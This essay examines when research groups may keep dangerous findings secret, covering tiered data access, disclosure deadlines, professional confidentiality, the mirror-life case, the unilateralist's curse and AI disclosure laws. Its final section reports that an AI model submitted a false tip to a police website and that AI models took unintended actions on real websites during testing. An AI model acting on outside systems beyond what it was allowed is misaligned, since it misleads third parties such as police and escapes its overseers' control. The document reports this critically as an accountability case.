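*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a non-profit organisation called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds that material in several tiers. Applicants give their identity, their workplace and their reason for wanting the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material secret. IBBIS can release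 material once the danger has passed, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft, where the project began, paid for an endowment to fund the system. The American biosecurity board wanted something similar for the bird flu papers in 2012, and the type H team could have used it a year later.

An outsider without access to the data learns that qualified people can check the work, but not whether anyone independent has done so. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the repaired software a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. The team included staff of IBBIS, which decides who may see the data, and of companies that make or use such software. The result may well be right, but a critical paper by independent researchers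 who had obtained the data through IBBIS would be better evidence that the access system works.

Tiers can also exclude people who need the information. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, whose agreements limited what they could tell others about the flaws they found. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says American lawmakers feared such limits could hinder wider defence efforts. Anthropic then told its partners they could share findings with other firms, governments, journalists and the public. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality.

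An approved reader can also pass the material on. Letting people use something without giving them a copy can reduce this risk. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers for AI tools and point out that managed access allows oversight of how people use them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a system called SecureDNA, which encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. A DNA company can therefore use the list without being able to read it, but it can judge the list's quality only by seeing which orders the system stops.

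### Telling the people affected and setting a deadline

A software researcher who privately reports a flaw typically gives the program's maintainer 90 days to fix it before publishing. The researcher knows from the start that others will check her claim, and the maintainer can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. A rigid deadline can cause conflict, as it did between Google and Microsoft in 2015 after Google published a flaw under its 90-day rule.

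AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the final share fixed will be higher.

From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* nevertheless cuts the usual limit from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or to 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Once a fix exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 more days before publishing the full details, so that users can install the fix. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers with similar AI models will soon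 find the same flaws, but they may also lead to more unfixed flaws being published.

A fixed deadline is a poor fit for the group with A and B. The group has no manufacturer to warn, and if no defence exists by the deadline, publication gives attackers the route. Babbush and colleagues justified withholding their circuits by pointing out that computer security researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Trail of Bits replied that a zero-knowledge proof can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also rely on the technical details.

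### What each method can certify

The group could combine several of these methods by publishing its estimates with and without the secret reasons, committing to the full argument along with the dissenting member's objection, and letting an arbiter chosen by its critics read both. Outsiders would then have some grounds to think that the group weighed the evidence sensibly and was right to keep the secret, although no calculation can certify this.

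| Method | Possession of the finding | Date | Correctness | Good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | No | Only for what the group publishes | Only for the published reasons | Slowly, through a record of forecasts |
| Trusted arbiter | Yes, if outsiders trust the arbiter | Yes, if the arbiter keeps a dated copy | As far as the arbiter can test it | The arbiter's opinion |
| Commitment | Only once the group opens it | Yes, from when others first saw the code | No, but readers can check once it is open | No, but readers can judge once it is open |
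| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, from publication | Yes, if a program can test the claim | No |
| Tiered access | Yes, to approved readers | Yes, if the holder records it | Approved readers can check | Approved readers can judge |
| Disclosure with a deadline | To the people affected at once, to everyone later | Yes, if the recipient confirms it | The people affected can check at once, everyone later | Everyone can judge after the deadline |

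## When a professional exception is justified, and who decides

Outsiders can sometimes check that a group holds a dangerous finding, but this doesn't show whether the group is entitled to keep it secret. Doctors and lawyers must keep quiet about most of what people confide in them, and the public accepts this. Researchers on catastrophic risks could ask for a similar professional exception, meaning a recognised permission to keep certain secrets under stated conditions.

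### What doctors and lawyers keep secret

Sissela Bok set out the case for professional confidentiality in her book *Secrets* (1983). Lee lists Bok's reasons in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*. People should control information about themselves, and they should be free to share it with someone they trust. Anyone who promises to keep a secret has a duty to keep it, and a professional's promise carries extra weight because it is useful to society. For instance, a patient who feared gossip might not see a doctor.

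The first two reasons don't justify secrecy for the group that discovered how to combine techniques A and B, because the combination isn't personal information about anyone. The group's members may have promised one another silence, but that isn't enough, because people can promise to keep quiet about almost anything, including a crime. The remaining reason is the benefit to society.

These professions also allow exceptions to confidentiality when someone is in danger. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens to hurt someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* assesses a threat by whether it is credible, clear, serious and imminent. American lawyers have changed their rules several times. The 1908 rules let a lawyer reveal a client's plan to commit a crime. The 1983 rules allowed this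 only to prevent "imminent death or substantial bodily harm", and didn't require it even then. Bok, in *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?*, pointed out that a lawyer might have to stay silent about a client's plan to sell a dangerously defective car, because the deaths wouldn't be imminent. The bar dropped the word "imminent" in 2002.

The analogy with dangerous research is weakest here. Danger to other people is a reason for a lawyer to break confidentiality, but it is the group's reason for secrecy. It may also be a reason for the group to speak, since anyone who could build a defence would want a warning. A lawyer's client also knows about the secret, can release the lawyer from her promise, and can complain to a licensing body if she breaks it. The people whom A and B might kill don't know there is a secret, and nobody licenses the researchers.

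The analogy holds better for the weaknesses of professional secrecy. In the early 1980s accountants, bankers and social workers were also claiming a duty of confidentiality, and Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, observed that such a duty partly serves to reinforce a claim to professional status. Lawyers say that clients would tell them less without strict secrecy, but Bok found no persuasive evidence for this. She argued that anyone who defends secrecy by its benefits to society must show that those benefits exist and outweigh the harm. MIRI makes the same kind of claim when it says that its researchers think better in private.

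### Defending the practice in public

In Bok's view, a profession's exceptions to ordinary morality should be few and publicly justified, and the people who use them should be held strictly accountable. The public can withdraw an exception it has openly granted if people abuse it. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson similarly argued that government officials may sometimes keep a policy secret, but that the decision to allow that kind of secrecy should itself be public.

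A research group can disclose its rule for withholding findings without revealing the findings themselves. For example, it could announce that it withholds any technique that would let a few people kill thousands, until a defence exists. Outsiders could then argue about the rule, and it would work just as well as before. A rule of withholding embarrassing accidents would work only while it stayed secret, because readers who knew about it would treat the group's silence about accidents as a bad sign.

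A group can pass the test too easily if it only imagines the public's response, because it can always imagine a sensible public that agrees. The group has to publish the rule and let critics object, though it could still break the rule in private. Bok warned that the usual reasons for collective secrecy, such as survival, can also shield a practice from scrutiny.

Scientists who publish everything should have to pass the same test. Some say their job is to make discoveries and that society will deal with the results. Bok thought they were assuming that some larger process will put everything right and will always have time to do so. Neither assumption is safe if a discovery could cause a catastrophe.

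### Conditions for an exception

A defensible rule would need conditions that a reviewer could check. First, the harm must be specific and severe, so the group must be able to tell the reviewer who could misuse the finding and how. MIRI's fear that any deep insight might one day help someone build dangerous AI would not qualify. As MIRI could object, this condition excludes ideas whose dangers nobody can foresee, but a rule that covered unforeseeable dangers would cover nearly all research. A few months' delay while colleagues look for dangerous uses is much easier to defend.

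Secrecy must also significantly delay others from finding the same thing. If they would find it within a few weeks, the protection may not justify the loss of corrections and public trust.

The third condition is that no narrower restriction would be enough. The type H team, for example, could have kept its sequence from the public and still shared it with government laboratories. A group should also have to give a separate justification for each thing it withholds.

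Someone outside the group must review the decision, and the reviewer should gain neither money nor credit from it. She also needs the power to send the finding to people who could build a defence. Otherwise, the group could ignore her as easily as Arnon's team ignored the federal officials.

Permission to keep a secret should also expire on a set date, so that the group has to apply again and persuade a different reviewer. This is better than automatic publication, which would be reckless if nobody had found a defence. A secret could still last for decades, but not just because everyone had forgotten to reconsider it.

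The hardest condition to meet safely is disclosing that secrets exist. An announcement can attract attackers, but so can a conspicuous silence. A group could immediately tell the reviewer that it is withholding a finding, and she could publish a yearly count of such findings by broad field, such as "four in biology", which would reveal very little to an attacker.

The exception must not cover misconduct or accidents, which researchers can usually report without revealing their findings. If a report would reveal a security gap to attackers, the laboratory can leave out that detail until it has closed the gap.

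Very few groups could meet all these conditions today, mainly because most fields have no suitable reviewer. IBBIS plays a similar role for one set of biological data. Elsewhere, a group would have to choose its own reviewer and might choose a friend.

### The mirror-life group

One group of biologists came close to following such a procedure. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones. Scientists had begun working towards mirror bacteria, which would reverse both. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that such bacteria might be dangerous and took his concern to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy. According to The New York Times (2024), those experts brought people working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists.

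The group then spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that it was wrong. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," one member told The New York Times. "And we failed." Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

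In December 2024 the group published a 299-page technical report and an article in *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues say in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical at first. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and they invited other scientists to look for flaws in the analysis. One copy of their manuscript still has "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" at the top of every page. Several members of the group, including Kate Adamala, gave up their own work on mirror cells.

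The group gave two reasons for going public. Without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably go on to build mirror bacteria. And attackers could do little with the warning, because building the bacteria would take many skilled people and a large budget. Governments could restrict the key steps in the meantime. James Smith, who helped coordinate the group, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

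| Condition | The mirror-life group |
|---|---|
| Specific and severe harm | Yes, though the analysis is uncertain |
| Real delay before rediscovery | Unclear, since others had already mentioned the danger in print |
| No narrower restriction would do | Yes, for private discussion while the group tested the idea |
| Outside review | Partly: sceptical experts looked for mistakes, but many became authors |
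| End date | No known date, but the group published |
| Openness that secrets exist | Apparently not until publication |
| No cover for misconduct or accidents | No sign of any |

This case is good evidence that scientists can deliberate in private and then publish their reasons. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert who wasn't involved, called it "a role model of responsible science". The case is weaker evidence about long-term secrecy because the group was in an unusually easy position: the people most likely to build the dangerous thing were its own colleagues, and it could stop them only by telling them. The group with A and B has found something cheap, so a public warning would help attackers much more than in this case.

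The decision also depended on how soon mirror life could be created, which members disagreed about. Most synthetic biologists who work on the subject expect it to take 10 to 30 years. But Smith told 80,000 Hours that co-author George Church thinks it might happen within a couple of years, and that AI could shorten the time. He now worries most about people who might want to make mirror bacteria to cause harm. If Church is right, such people could use the information in the warning sooner than most of the group expected, but governments would also have needed the warning sooner.

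### Ten groups with the same secret

The mirror-life scientists decided together. Suppose instead that ten groups separately discover how to combine A and B, and each decides alone whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, and every group wants to do the right thing, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that no group makes one is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group publishes.

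Under the unilateralist's curse, the group that most overrates publication decides for everyone. This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish or biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

A majority vote would nearly eliminate the problem, because at least six of the ten groups would have to make the same mistake for the finding to be published, which happens about 0.015% of the time. Giving each group a veto would create the opposite problem. If the finding is actually safe, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one group will block it about 65% of the time.

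| Rule | Chance of publishing a dangerous finding | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six groups must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Every group must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Giving everyone a veto may still be right if publishing a dangerous finding would be far worse than withholding a safe one, but it is likely to suppress a lot of harmless work. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

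The vote works this well only if the groups' mistakes are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten groups trust the same flawed experiment and wrongly conclude that publication is safe. If each group's total chance of error is still 10%, the chance that someone publishes falls from 65% to about 45%, but the chance that a majority gets it wrong rises from 0.015% to about 5%. Shared biases therefore make a vote much less reliable, and researchers in a small field often share teachers, funders and assumptions.

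A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that if 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, a majority vote just reflects the guru's opinion. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". In practice, each group could write down its judgement before learning what the others think. This would reduce the pressure to conform, but it wouldn't help if all the groups had read the same misleading paper.

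Groups with the same finding may not know about one another, and looking for others who have it could spread it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each group should ask whether publishing would still be justified if its own estimate were the most optimistic. In one version of their model, the true value of publishing and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should publish if its estimate is above 0. With two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A group that thinks publication is only slightly beneficial should therefore stay silent if several others probably have the same finding.

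### When the lone dissenter is right

The main objection to this advice is that people who defied their colleagues have often done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back, so another reason to conform would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't.

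Ellsberg's case differs from that of a group with a dangerous technique because he revealed how a government had behaved. Many of the people with access to the information had taken part in the policy, so they were the wrong people to vote on whether the public should know. In the late 1970s, by contrast, the staff of *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of a hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known, and published it to protest against nuclear secrecy. A dissenter should need the agreement of others to publish a weapon design, but not to expose misconduct.

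It is also unclear who should vote on a technique. If only people able to carry out a project can vote, enthusiasts will be overrepresented, because those who thought it a bad idea may have stopped developing the necessary skills. For mirror life, this rule would eventually exclude the scientists who gave up their work because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision would affect. That is fairer, but millions of people can't vote on a technique and also keep it secret. A small panel could include people chosen to represent them, such as public health officials.

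### Review before publication

A regular review before publication would give researchers such a panel before they need it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report a survey of 524 machine learning researchers from autumn 2019. 59% agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before it is published, though they didn't necessarily want anyone to have the power to forbid publication. 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of trained models.

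The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers answered it before AI could write useful programs or find flaws in ciphers, and only 17% of those invited took part. But it shows that support for review was already common when the dangers were much less obvious.

Strict review might push dangerous work outside the review system. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) considers whether a "black market" for research might form, in which researchers release rejected papers by other routes and avoid the criticism they would have received at a journal. The institute thought this unlikely, because researchers need respected publications to advance their careers. That is only partly reassuring, because a researcher can post a rejected paper online the same day, and a company can use a finding without publishing it.

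The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also suggests keeping a public list of rejected papers and the reasons for rejecting them, so that people could see whether reviewers were biased. For dangerous findings, a public list would show attackers which papers to look for. A confidential list with published totals would be safer, and auditors could still check it for bias.

Reviewers who wait for a manuscript can also act too late, as the bird flu dispute showed. Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to anticipate the danger before the work begins, when a group can still change the experiment. This wouldn't have caught the type H toxin, which nobody had set out to make, so a review board would need to consider unexpected results as well as plans.

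### What the law requires of AI companies

Lawmakers have begun to decide what AI companies may keep secret. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage the most serious risks. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

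| | What companies may leave out | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Special protection for staff who work on catastrophic risks |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Companies may redact what they publish | 72 hours | General employment law |
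| European Union (AI Act and code of practice) | The EU's AI Office gets detailed reports, and the public gets at most a summary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | General EU law, which in some cases protects going to the press |

California's redaction rule comes closest to the conditions for an exception. A company that redacts information must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something was removed and whether the company gives safety or commerce as the reason. However, the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that reason routinely, and it doesn't set a date when the redaction must end.

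Other governments are adding outside checks. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. Developers would find it much harder to mislead an inspector who can demand the full document than a reader who sees only the redacted one.

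Some of the most capable models may also fall outside some of SB 53's requirements. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

### The false police tip

An incident at Anthropic tested the rule that an exception must not cover accidents. In July 2026 its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal use. It described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

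No exception for dangerous research could justify keeping the false tip secret. Disclosing it wouldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, and the police needed to know in case they wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person. But the two-month delay includes the time before Anthropic noticed, so it doesn't prove that the company hid anything.

The reporting deadlines probably would not have helped either. Under SB 53, a serious incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a tip that ends up in a spam folder involves none of these. The 15-day deadline also starts only when a company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

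Lawmakers could require a company to tell the people affected as soon as it learns of an accident, however minor, and to publish a regular summary of its accidents. The summary would give the dates when each accident happened, when the company noticed it and when the company told someone. Companies might object to reporting thousands of trivial errors, so the rule could cover only actions that reach people or computer systems outside the company. The rule would have covered the false tip, and the three dates would have shown the Philadelphia police how much of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed and how much passed between then and Anthropic telling them.
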